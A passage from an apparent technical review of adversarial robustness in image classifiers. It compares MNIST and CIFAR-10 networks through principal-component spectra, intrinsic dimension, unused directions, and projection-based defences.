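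The most informative version keeps the 16 largest components and the 2,560 smallest, and leaves out the 496 in between. Adding the smallest components to the top 16 raised ordinary accuracy from 43% to 86%, but certified robust accuracy only from 31% to 35%. Adding the middle components instead raised certified robust accuracy to 61%. So the largest components contain little information about what is in a photograph, while the smallest contain a lot, but in a form that the robust network could hardly use.

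The 86% and the 35% come from different networks, so part of the gap could reflect their designs. To check, Prach and Lampert built a single architecture that could be trained for either accuracy or robustness on the full images. With one setting of the loss function, it reached 93.2% accuracy but no certified robustness. With another, it reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The design of robust networks therefore doesn't prevent them from being accurate, though no setting did well on both measures.

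They explain the 9% by saying that these directions have too little variance for any robust classifier to use. This is convincing for the last 1,024 components. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of an image in those components has a typical length of about 0.2. An attacker with a budget of 0.141 can erase most of it.

The argument is weaker for components 513 to 3,072 as a group. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.04, well below the budget, but together they give an image a typical length of about 2, or 14 times the budget. A robust classifier that combined many of them might exist, even if training did not find one. The experiment therefore shows that the information in these directions is much harder to use robustly, but not that it's impossible.

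### Which directions do attacks use?

If networks rely on low-variance directions, attacks should push images along them. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* reported this pattern in 2016 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of downsized photographs. Adversarial images had unusually large coordinates along the last principal components, which have the least variance, relative to the usual spread along each component. The effect was strong enough to detect attacks reliably.

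By itself, this is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it would also look unusually large in directions where real images hardly vary.

The weights of linear classifiers give more direct evidence for digits. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) found that linear classifiers trained on MNIST gave large weights to many components with very low variance, although the first component carried most of the information about the class. The problem therefore affects digits too, but the weights alone don't show how much of an MNIST network's accuracy depends on these components.

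*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that individual components in the middle of the spectrum contribute the most to adversarial perturbations, and that the top components contribute very little. The smallest components are therefore not necessarily the most important ones for an attacker. The Gaussian model allows for this, because a component with a small variance vᵢ has a large weight mᵢ/vᵢ only if the class means differ enough along it. The smallest components may contain too little class information for that.

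Tanner and colleagues restricted the attacker to certain directions. They trained linear classifiers to tell automobiles from trucks (classes 1 and 9) using the first 2,500 principal components of CIFAR-10, and to tell odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones using the first 500 components of Fashion-MNIST. They scored each component by how much it contributed to correct answers after allowing for an attack, and called those with high scores robust. The table gives the share of test images each classifier got wrong.

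| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Robust directions only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust directions only | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| All directions | 26.45% | 6.35% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks restricted to the non-robust directions did as much damage as unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to the robust directions did almost none. Tanner and colleagues found the same pattern, though less sharp, on Fashion-MNIST, and did not test MNIST digits. They chose the dividing line between robust and non-robust directions by hand so that the non-robust directions would account for most of the damage. The results therefore show that such a division exists, but are not an independent test of it.

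A second experiment varied which directions adversarial training protected. Protecting all directions equally, or protecting the low-variance ones most, worked better than protecting the high-variance ones most. On CIFAR-10, both also led to fewer mistakes on unaltered images, with error rates of 19.5% and 19.65% compared with 22.1%. Relying less on fragile directions did not reduce this classifier's accuracy, perhaps because the classifier had been overfitting. Its error on the training images was only about 7%.

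### Robust classifiers need more data

A robust classifier cannot use the easy information in narrow directions, so it must learn the class from the wide ones. Prach and Lampert proved that this can take vastly more training data. In their example, each image has d coordinates. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a huge table assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign is the label.

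An ordinary classifier can achieve perfect accuracy using only the sign of the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier must rely on the table, which has 2^(d−1) entries with no pattern. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning it requires training data that covers most of the table. If d is about log₂ n + 7 for n training images, the training set covers at most 1/64 of the entries, and robust accuracy stays below 51% on average, whatever the learning method. For a training set the size of MNIST's, 23 coordinates are enough to keep robust accuracy this low.

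Real images have patterns, so they should be less extreme than this. Prach and Lampert tested how much data matters by training robust networks on subsets of each training set, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite reached 78.1% after training with a million additional generated images.

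In the paper's only MNIST experiment on this question, more data also helped, but the curve levelled off as it neared 100%. This shows that 60,000 digits are nearly enough for a robust classifier at this budget, unlike 50,000 photographs, which are far too few.

Intrinsic dimension could explain that difference. Prach and Lampert also proved that if a robust classifier exists, then a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is robust too, once there are enough images. The number of images required grows exponentially with the dimension. They estimated that CIFAR-10 has 28 dimensions and calculated that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring nearest neighbours within a distance of about 1. Digits have about half as many intrinsic dimensions, so a training set of similar size covers them much more densely.

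This may be the most plausible way for low dimension to help digit networks, but it applies to networks trained to be robust. Kunhardt and colleagues measured networks with standard training, which can use the fragile information no matter how much data they have.

### Theories in which structure helps

Javanmard and Mehrabi studied when the most accurate classifier is automatically robust. In their model, each image comes from a short list of k hidden numbers z, called latent factors, through the formula

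x = φ(Wz).

W is a matrix that turns the k factors into d pixel values, and φ applies an increasing function to each pixel value separately. The factors have a Gaussian distribution with a different mean for each of two classes. The singular values of W measure how strongly the pixels respond to changes in the factors.

They define the boundary risk as the share of images that a classifier gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. When φ leaves the pixels unchanged, their proof shows that the boundary risk of the most accurate classifier under an l2 attack is at most

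ε / (√(2π) · σ_min),

where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of W. If σ_min is large, every change in the latent factors moves the image a long way, so the attacker has no cheap direction to exploit. In the two-direction example above, σ_min is 0.05 and the limit is about 8ε, which guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.125. If both standard deviations were 1, the limit would be 0.4ε.

Having few latent factors helps in this model because fewer singular values share the same total variation. If every pixel has a variance of 1 and all k singular values are equal, each is √(d/k). The limit on boundary risk is then proportional to ε√(k/d) for l2 attacks of size ε. An l-infinity attack of size ε can change the image by up to ε√d in l2 distance, so the limit for l-infinity attacks is proportional to ε√k.

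Javanmard and Mehrabi cite intrinsic dimensions of 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. If these are used as a rough guide to k, the formulas imply that digits should withstand l-infinity changes about 1.6 times as large as photographs do, but l2 changes only 0.8 times as large. In the FAB results, digits withstood changes about eleven times as large in l-infinity and five times as large in l2. The predicted l-infinity advantage is therefore much too small, and the l2 prediction is in the wrong direction.

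Neither dataset satisfies the model's assumptions. Both have ten classes, while the model assumes two. The sideways position of a pen stroke is one latent factor, but multiplying a single factor by fixed pixel weights cannot move the stroke. The model also requires the slope of φ to stay above a fixed minimum, but a function that turned smooth values into MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels would be almost flat over most of its range. If the latent factors included every direction in which the images vary, σ_min would be close to zero for both datasets and the guarantee would be vacuous.

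The theorem also covers only the most accurate possible classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi give an example of a classifier that uses only one pixel and stays vulnerable no matter how structured the data are. They prove that adversarial training avoids this problem for linear classifiers when φ leaves the pixels unchanged. The theorem does not establish which classifier standard training of a neural network would find.

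The image experiments used digits generated from simple statistical models of MNIST 0s and 6s, with no photographs for comparison. The reported boundary risk fell to zero as the number of latent factors shrank, even with an l2 budget of 12. The true risk can't be zero, because an attacker with that budget can turn any two images less than 24 apart into the same picture. To be 24 apart, a 0 and a 6 would have to be completely different in 576 of their 784 pixels. The attacks were designed to fool a separate neural network and then tried on the classifier, so they must have missed much smaller changes that would have worked.

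A newer theory deals with the shape of the whole spectrum. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider attacks that change a linear classifier's answer without changing the evidence for the true label. For Gaussian data and an l2 budget, the chance that such an attack exists for a random image is

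2Φ(ε · ‖w⊥‖ / s) − 1.

Here w⊥ is the part of the classifier's weights unrelated to the true rule, and s is the standard deviation of the classifier's score across images. An attacker can change the score by perturbing an image along w⊥, while a large s puts most images far from the boundary.

They then hold the total variance fixed and let the variances follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−β), so a larger β means a steeper spectrum. If the true rule depends only on the first principal component, a steeper spectrum makes every classifier harder to fool.

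Suppose there are 100 directions, ε is 1, and the classifier's weights have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rule. If all the variances are equal, the formula gives a 61% chance that an attack exists. With β = 1, the chance is 24% if the mistaken weights lie in the next ten components and 30% if they lie in the remaining 89. The frequency statistics of photographs imply a β of roughly 1, since the variance falls to a quarter each time the number of wave patterns quadruples.

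By this theory, networks trained on photographs should be harder to fool than networks trained on digits, because photographs have a steeper spectrum. The theory probably fails for CIFAR-10 because of its assumption that the first component determines the class. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, the top 16 components of CIFAR-10 supported only 43% test accuracy, so the first component alone can't determine the class. MNIST may come closer to meeting this assumption, if Bhagoji and colleagues' result for linear classifiers holds more generally, but its pixel values are mostly black or white and far from Gaussian.

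Tanner and colleagues also analysed power-law spectra, and in their model a steeper spectrum leaves fewer robust directions. Both papers study linear classifiers on Gaussian data. The main difference is that Tanner and colleagues made every direction equally important for the label, so a steeper spectrum put more of the useful information into directions with little variance. CIFAR-10, where components with 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy, looks much more like their model.

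## Can low-dimensional data make a network easier to fool?

Low-dimensional data can make a network easier to fool, because training on such data does not determine how the network responds to changes that never appear in the data. Melamed and colleagues and Haldar and colleagues prove versions of this for small networks, and experiments that add empty borders to digits support it. This effect runs against the explanation that digit networks are harder to fool because digits are low-dimensional. However, neither theory accounts for the difference between digits and photographs, since both predict that digit networks should be very slightly easier to fool when the images are the same size.

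### Weights that training never corrects

Suppose one pixel is blank in every training image. The network multiplies that pixel's value by a weight, which starts out random. Since the pixel's value is always zero, the weight has no effect on the loss, and training doesn't change it. An attacker can then make the pixel nonzero, and the network's response will depend on the weight's random starting value.

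The same is true of any direction in which the data don't vary. If the digits in the 2021 study had three identical colour channels, no training image was redder than it was green. In that case, adding red to a pixel and removing the same amount of green is a change in an unused direction, or an off-subspace perturbation. The equivalent term for curved data is off-manifold. Such changes shouldn't affect how a network classifies an image, because they don't bring it any closer to the images of another class.

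Melamed and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m units and d pixel values as input:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The list wᵢ holds the weights from the pixels to unit i, and uᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. Unit i is active for an image x if wᵢ · x is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian number with variance 1/d, and each uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent changes only the wᵢ. All the training images lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused.

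The proof has four steps:

1. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of the image itself. Training therefore only ever adds multiples of training images to wᵢ.
2. The training images have no component in the unused directions, so the part of wᵢ in those directions keeps its random starting value.
3. The slope of N in the unused directions is the sum of these random parts over the active units, each multiplied by uᵢ. If k of the m units are active, each of the ℓ entries of that sum has a variance of k/(md).
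4. A random vector with ℓ such entries has a typical length of √(kℓ/(md)) and is rarely much shorter.

The theorem allows some margin for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the slope in the unused directions is at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

This slope gets steeper as the data leave more directions unused. The formula does not include the number of training images, so collecting more images of the same kind would not help.

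### What the bound gives for digits and photographs

Real images don't lie exactly in a small subspace, but the components that hold 95% of the variance can stand in for one. That leaves 631 of 784 directions unused for MNIST and 2,856 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If half the units are active, the bound is

- √(0.5 × 0.805 / 2) = 0.45 for MNIST, and
- √(0.5 × 0.930 / 2) = 0.48 for CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 network has the steeper slope, which is consistent with its being easier to fool, but the difference is only about 7%. Under the FAB attack in l2, a standard CIFAR-10 network was nearly five times as easy to fool as an MNIST network. Changing the cutoff would not close much of this gap, because the bound depends on the share of directions left unused, and that share is already large for both datasets.

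Even this small difference comes from the number of values in each image file. The 2021 study enlarged each digit to 3,072 values. If the digits still needed about 153 components, about 2,919 directions would be unused, and the bound for digits would rise to 0.49, slightly above the one for photographs.

Read strictly, the theorem counts only directions with no variance at all, which favours photographs more clearly. MNIST has at least 65 such directions at its original size, which gives a bound of 0.14. The enlarged digits have at least 2,353, apart from rounding effects, which gives 0.44. CIFAR-10 probably has none, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. Yet networks were harder to fool on the enlarged digits than on the photographs.

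The theorem concerns only the slope, so this doesn't refute it. How far an attacker has to move an image also depends on the initial size of N(x). A network that separates digits by a wide margin could withstand steeper slopes than one that barely separates cats from dogs. If so, the margin, which the theorem does not predict, decides which network is more robust.

### One direction that fools every image

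A steep slope doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, because units switch on and off as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which they construct a perturbation.

An attacker can fool the network on an image with a positive output by adding up the random parts of the weights for all units with negative uᵢ, subtracting those for all units with positive uᵢ, and moving the image in the resulting direction. This raises the input to the units with negative uᵢ without raising the input to those with positive uᵢ, so N(x) falls. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each unit's random part has a squared length of about ℓ/d, while its overlap with the sum of the others is about √(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than m, each unit responds mainly to its own part of the perturbation.

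The direction is the same for every image, apart from a reversal of sign between the two classes. Only the distance depends on the image, and it is at most

8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the network's current answer.

By the time training stalls, N(x) for the images nearest the boundary is at most about (log d)². The length of an image grows much faster, in proportion to √d if pixel values stay on the same scale, so in very high dimensions the perturbation is tiny compared with the image.

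The theorem is of little use at the size of MNIST or CIFAR-10 because it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With the 95% subspaces, this limits the network to three hidden units for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10, whereas the one-hidden-layer network in the 2021 study had 7,500. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement as a technical limitation of their proof.

The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the current answer, the guarantee for MNIST is that an adversarial example exists within an l2 distance of about 50 × N(x). An l2 change of 28 can turn any 784-pixel image into any other, so the guarantee is informative only if N(x) is below about 0.55.

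### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If the weakness comes from leftover random weights, shrinking those weights should remove it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the slope in the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits this slope to at most 1/√d, so fooling the network through the unused directions takes a change comparable in size to the image itself. For MNIST, the starting weights would be about 40 times smaller than usual.

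The other remedy is l2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The training images counteract this shrinkage only in the used directions. In the unused directions, the random part of the weights is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001, for example, shrinking it 40-fold takes about 37,000 steps.

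Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network. They used two datasets with 784 values per input: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. After training, they attacked 200 points with PGD in three ways: within the data's subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction.

Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks harder but had little effect on attacks within the subspace. The unrestricted attacks had evidently relied on the unused directions. The experiment shows that the mechanism can affect digits, at least when they have exactly 32 dimensions, but there is no equivalent experiment with photographs.

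### Does the weakness disappear with enough training?

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover random weights are not the main cause of adversarial examples, because their influence vanishes if training runs for long enough. They rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li about two-layer networks of this kind. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a combination of the training images. If those images all lie in a subspace, the combination lies in it too.

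The two accounts are compatible. The random part never changes, as Melamed and colleagues say, but the trained part grows until the random part is negligible by comparison.

Reaching that state could take an impractically long time, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as N(x) grows. When N(x) is about 44, or (log 784)², the slope is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so further training has almost no effect. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in practice, because training time is finite.

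### The dimension gap

In their own theory, a weakness related to the dimension gap remains after training has converged. The gap is g = D − r, where D is the ambient dimension and r is the intrinsic dimension.

In the model, the images form several clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Each image starts as a signal with r coordinates, which a fixed matrix maps into D-dimensional pixel space without changing any distances. Each cluster has its own random shift, which is added to every image in the cluster and affects all D pixel values. Finally, each image gets a little noise.

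A converged network's weights are combinations of training images, so they include these shifts. Outside the signal's subspace, the weights respond to each cluster's shift, and on real images this response acts as a constant added to each unit's input. Haldar and colleagues call this part of the weights "volatile biases". An attacker can change the constant by moving an image in the direction that separates one class's shifts from the other's. This leaves the signal unchanged, so a person would still recognise the image.

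How far must the attacker go? If the variance of the shifts is proportional to r/D, the theorem implies that an off-manifold perturbation exists whose size is at most proportional to

- √r × √(D/g) in the l2 norm, and
- √r × √(2D log(2g)) / g in the l-infinity norm.

As the gap grows with r fixed, the l2 size falls at first and then levels off, while the l-infinity size goes to zero because the attacker can spread the same total change over more and more pixels.

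The theorem describes only how these sizes scale. With the constants in the published proof, its assumptions can hold only if the intrinsic dimension is above about two million, while MNIST's is about 13.

Haldar and colleagues checked the scaling with simulated data. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points with an intrinsic dimension of 100, then varied the ambient dimension. They measured robustness as the perturbation size at which PGD reduced accuracy to 10%. The results for off-manifold attacks matched the prediction. As the ambient dimension grew, unrestricted attacks also moved points less within the data's subspace and more outside it. Regularisation and starting with weights 100 times smaller each improved robustness only slightly, which is good evidence that leftover random weights were not the main cause here.

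A second simulation held the ambient dimension at 2,000 and varied the intrinsic dimension. Networks became more robust as the intrinsic dimension rose, which contradicts the low-dimension explanation. But each added dimension also increased the distance between clusters. That separation alone could explain the result, so the simulation does not show that a higher intrinsic dimension makes networks more robust when the classes are equally far apart.

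### Grey borders and larger photographs

Researchers cannot change the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digits at will, but they can add pixels to the images. Haldar and colleagues put a grey border around each MNIST image, with every border pixel set to 0.5. A border P pixels wide makes each side 28 + 2P pixels long, so P = 3 gives a 34 × 34 image with 1,156 pixels instead of the original 784.

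The border is the same in every image, so it doesn't change the distances between images and only adds zeros to their singular values. A classifier that ignored the border would be exactly as robust as one trained on the original digits.

Wider borders made small convolutional networks easier to fool in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The training was repeated 30 times for each border width. The l2 change needed to fool the networks levelled off, as the theory predicts. Fashion-MNIST gave the same pattern under l-infinity attacks.

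Adding a border made the networks easier to fool, even though the digits themselves did not change. This is the clearest experimental evidence that unused directions can harm robustness. It also counts against the version of the low-dimension explanation in which networks are harder to fool when the data occupy a smaller share of pixel space, because the border lowers that share.

The choice of grey probably matters. In a fully connected network, a border pixel fixed at 0 would never affect the weights attached to it, but one fixed at 0.5 does, because raising its weight has the same effect as adding a constant. The network can therefore spread a constant over hundreds of border pixels, each of which an attacker can alter. This resembles the volatile biases in the theory, though the theory doesn't cover convolutional networks' use of the same filters on the border and the digit.

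The third experiment used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels on a side. The intrinsic dimension barely changes with resolution, so nearly all the added pixels widen the gap between it and the ambient dimension. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks for 20 epochs at each size and reached about 99% accuracy. The networks were easier to fool at higher resolutions under PGD attacks with l-infinity budgets of up to 16/255.

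This experiment cannot separate the effect of the dimension gap from that of the number of pixels. The square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues makes no assumption about the data and predicts the same trend, with vulnerability increasing fivefold from 64 to 320 pixels on a side.

For images, the dimension gap (ambient minus intrinsic dimension) is almost the same as the ambient dimension. With intrinsic dimensions of about 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10, the gaps are about 771 and 3,044, or 98% and 99% of the ambient dimension. In practice, a theory based on the gap therefore depends almost entirely on the number of pixel values.

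Haldar and colleagues also suggest why adversarial training helps. It uses images perturbed in every direction around each original, so the training data fill all D dimensions and the gap disappears. This would also explain why robust networks need so much data. They did not test this interpretation.

### Testing the theory on digits and objects

At their original sizes, the two datasets fit this theory. CIFAR-10's gap is about four times as large as MNIST's, and its networks are easier to fool.

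The predicted difference in l2 is negligible, however. In the model, a signal has a length of about √r, so the change an attacker needs, relative to the signal, is proportional to √(D/g), which is 1.01 for MNIST and 1.00 for CIFAR-10. In l-infinity, the corresponding formula implies that digits should withstand changes about 1.8 times as large as photographs do, and nearly all of that advantage comes from digit images having fewer pixels. The ratios found with the FAB attack are much larger, at nearly five in l2 and about eleven in l-infinity.

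In the 2021 study, the enlarged digits had a gap of about 3,059, slightly larger than the photographs' gap. The digit networks remained four to nine times as robust by the study's measure, although according to the theory their advantage should have disappeared.

Any harm from unused directions must therefore be small compared with whatever makes digits easier to defend. The two effects can coexist because the padding experiment compares digits with the same digits in a larger frame, while the 2021 study compares digits with photographs in a frame of the same size. Unused pixels may well have made the digit networks less robust, but those networks were still harder to fool than the ones trained on photographs.

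A related theory could better fit the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 because it covers directions in which the data vary a little, whereas Melamed and colleagues assume no variation at all in such directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) starts from two classes that overlap in the directions where the data vary most, so the best classifier must use the low-variance directions to tell them apart. Gradient descent learns those directions very slowly, and training ends before the boundary is as far from both classes as it could be.

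CIFAR-10 seems to meet these conditions. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, accuracy was poor when only its widest directions were used, so its classes overlap heavily in those directions. If digit classes overlap less, a digit network needs the slow directions less and should learn a better boundary. In this theory, robustness depends on which directions carry information about the class, so the number of dimensions alone would not predict it.

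### Attacks on the blank borders of digits

Attacks on MNIST networks do use directions in which digits never vary. Carlini and Wagner found this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) while examining the 2016 method, which detects attacks by their unusually large coordinates along the last principal components. For each test image, they searched for the nearest adversarial example in l2 distance and measured how far it extended along each component.

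On MNIST, the adversarial images looked normal along the first components but extended much further than real digits along the last ones. This happened because a typical attack gives small nonzero values to pixels in the blank border, which are essentially always zero in real digits. The last 74 components, which hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, consist almost entirely of these border pixels.

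On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images, although the 2016 paper had reported one. Photographs, unlike MNIST digits, have no pixels that are always blank. The attacks also changed the CIFAR-10 images much less. In other tests in Carlini and Wagner's paper, changing a network's answer to a chosen wrong label took an average l2 change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

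A rough calculation shows why the smaller changes would be hard to notice. Spread evenly over 3,072 components, a change of 0.169 is about 0.003 in each. Real CIFAR-10 photographs vary by more than that, about 0.006 on average, even in the last 1,024 components. On MNIST, a change of 2.05 spread evenly over 784 components is about 0.07 in each. Real digits have practically no variation in the last 74, so the change would be easier to notice there.

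MNIST has truly unused directions, yet its networks are harder to fool than CIFAR-10 networks. Attackers also don't need those directions. Carlini and Wagner could change only the first principal components of an image and still fool the network without being detected.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how PGD's success depends on the number of directions available to it, which bears on how much the blank pixels could contribute. They restricted each attack to a randomly chosen subspace, for example by letting it change only some of the pixels. If the attacker controls a share s of the directions, success depends on s × ε for l-infinity attacks and on √s × ε for l2 attacks, where ε is the attack budget. An attacker with a quarter of the directions therefore needs four times the l-infinity budget or twice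 the l2 budget for the same success. At a fixed budget, success dropped sharply only when s fell below about 10%.

The 65 pixels that are blank throughout MNIST make up 8.3% of each image. If they were as useful to an attacker as 65 random pixels, an attack confined to them would need an l-infinity change about 12 times the usual size. For the standard network tested with FAB, that would be about 0.8 per pixel, enough to turn blank paper nearly black. So the blank pixels alone are probably a minor weakness, though an attacker can change other pixels too.

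Godfrey and colleagues derive their rule from a simple linear classifier, without assuming anything about the dimension of the data. They also cite earlier work showing that adversarial examples tended to leave the surface on which the data lie, and that vulnerability grew with the number of unused directions, those in which the data don't vary. Both the rule and the earlier work suggest that extra directions help an attacker, but the rule does not distinguish between used and unused directions.

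### The regions that networks assign to a class

To study the directions that the data leaves unused, Salvatore and colleagues asked how many dimensions are occupied by all the images that a network confidently labels "cat", rather than by real photographs of cats alone.

They defined a class's region as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%, and repeated this process up to a million times.

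For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of these images was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The paper's summary instead uses the TwoNN method, which gives about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500, probably far more, for the network's region. By either measure, the network confidently labels a vast range of images that look nothing like photographs.

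Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, every image of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate this with a flat ellipsoid placed at random in pixel space. The mean squared difference between a coordinate of a random image and the same coordinate of the ellipsoid's centre is 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072.

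The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 change of about 7, while the FAB attack fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network with a change of only 0.21.

They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness:

- Networks with higher robust accuracy should have class regions with fewer dimensions. They did, although the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250.
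- The distance from a random image to a region should grow as the region's dimension falls. It did, from a squared distance near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern and were slightly shorter.

In the most robust networks, some classes had regions with far fewer dimensions than average. One network with 71% robust accuracy had participation ratios of 80 for deer and 133 for dogs, and the sampled images for those classes were recognisable as animals. Samples from nearly all other regions looked like noise.

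The second result is partly a product of the sampling method. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change to a noise image, the sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network, so a short distance guarantees a high measured dimension. The link with robust accuracy is more informative because the accuracy figures come from separate attacks on real photographs, but it is still a correlation. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise the accuracy without one causing the other.

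Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the dimension of the network's regions matters more than the dimension of the data or the number of pixels. They also found similar results in ImageNet networks and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They did not test digit networks, so the study doesn't show whether the regions for "3" or "7" are smaller than those for "cat" or "truck". If they are right, a standard MNIST network's regions should fill less of pixel space than a standard CIFAR-10 network's, even though digits leave at least as many directions unused when the images are the same size.

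## Does compressing the images make networks harder to fool?

Compressing images can make a network harder to fool, but not nearly enough to explain why networks trained on digits are harder to fool than networks trained on photographs. Reducing MNIST digits from 784 dimensions to 40 roughly doubled the change an attacker needed to fool a small network. Compression gives no protection against attacks that use the remaining dimensions, and in one experiment it made adversarially trained digit networks less robust.

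### Why projection stops only some attacks

The simplest kind of compression is projection, which rebuilds each image from its coordinates along the top k principal components of the training data. The network trains on the rebuilt images, and every test image, including any that an attacker has changed, goes through the same projection.

Write Π for the projection and split a perturbation δ into a part inside the kept subspace and a part outside it. For centred images,

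Π(x + δ) = Πx + δ_inside.

Projection removes all of the perturbation outside the kept subspace and leaves the part inside unchanged. An attacker who knows about the projection can use the entire l2 budget inside that subspace, so projection helps against such an attacker only if the network would otherwise have been easier to fool along the discarded directions. An attacker who doesn't know about it wastes part of the budget, which can make the defence look much better than it is.

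### Projection on digits

Bhagoji and colleagues tested this defence on MNIST in 2017. A network could in principle learn the projection itself, because its first layer can apply any linear operation to the pixels, but standard training does not push its weights towards that solution.

The table shows the share of correctly classified test images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. With the images reduced to 80 components, the linear classifier's clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. The neural network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and its clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7% with 40 components.

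| Classifier | Attack and budget | Attacker knew of projection? | Fooled without projection | Fooled with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Optimal l2, 0.5 | No | 99% | 2% |
| Linear | Optimal l2, 0.5 | Yes | 99% | 20% |
| Neural network | FGSM, 0.05 | Yes | 42% | 10% |
| Neural network | FGSM, 0.11 | Yes | 92% | 49% |
| Neural network | Carlini–Wagner l2, 1.0 | Yes | about 65% | 30% |

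Projection protected the linear classifier much less when the attacker knew about it. At an l2 budget of 1.0, attacks designed for the unprotected classifier fooled the projected one on 3.4% of images, while attacks designed for the projected classifier fooled it on about half.

Projection still helped against informed attackers. The l2 change needed to fool the linear classifier on half the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95. The neural network gained less. Fooling it on 60% of images took a change 2.2 times as large with FGSM and 1.7 times as large with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. A convolutional network improved only marginally, and Bhagoji and colleagues suggest this is because projection removes local detail that convolutional filters use.

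They also tried a softer method, anti-whitening, which keeps every component. It multiplies each one by a power of its standard deviation, which makes the small components even smaller. A classifier can still use them, but only by giving them even larger weights. At an l2 budget of 1.5, a one-step attack fooled the classifier on 72% of images without a defence, 39% with projection onto 40 components, and 34% with anti-whitening. Accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher with anti-whitening than with projection.

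Anti-whitening made the network harder to fool without changing the number of nonzero singular values, so a drop in dimension can't explain this result. The network became harder to fool because it relied less on low-variance directions, and removing those directions is only one way to reduce that reliance.

### Attacks confined to the discarded directions

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well an attack works when it can use only the directions that a projection would discard. They gave PGD full access to a network that does not project its inputs, but let it change images only along the last 2,452 principal components of CIFAR-10. The first 620 components hold 99% of the variance.

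These attacks fooled the network far more often than random noise of the same size, so the discarded low-variance directions are a weakness. But the attacks needed roughly four times the l-infinity budget of ordinary PGD to succeed about as often. Under Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attacker restricted to a random 80% of directions should need only about 1.25 times the budget. The discarded directions were therefore less useful to the attacker than random ones, and most of the network's vulnerability must have involved the first 620 components.

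The experiment may understate how weak ordinary networks are. This network was trained on images with added noise that had a standard deviation of 0.15 per pixel. Photographs typically vary by only about 0.03 along each of the discarded components, so the noise would have hidden most of the information there, and the network would have learned not to rely on it. The restricted attack also took only 5 steps, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD.

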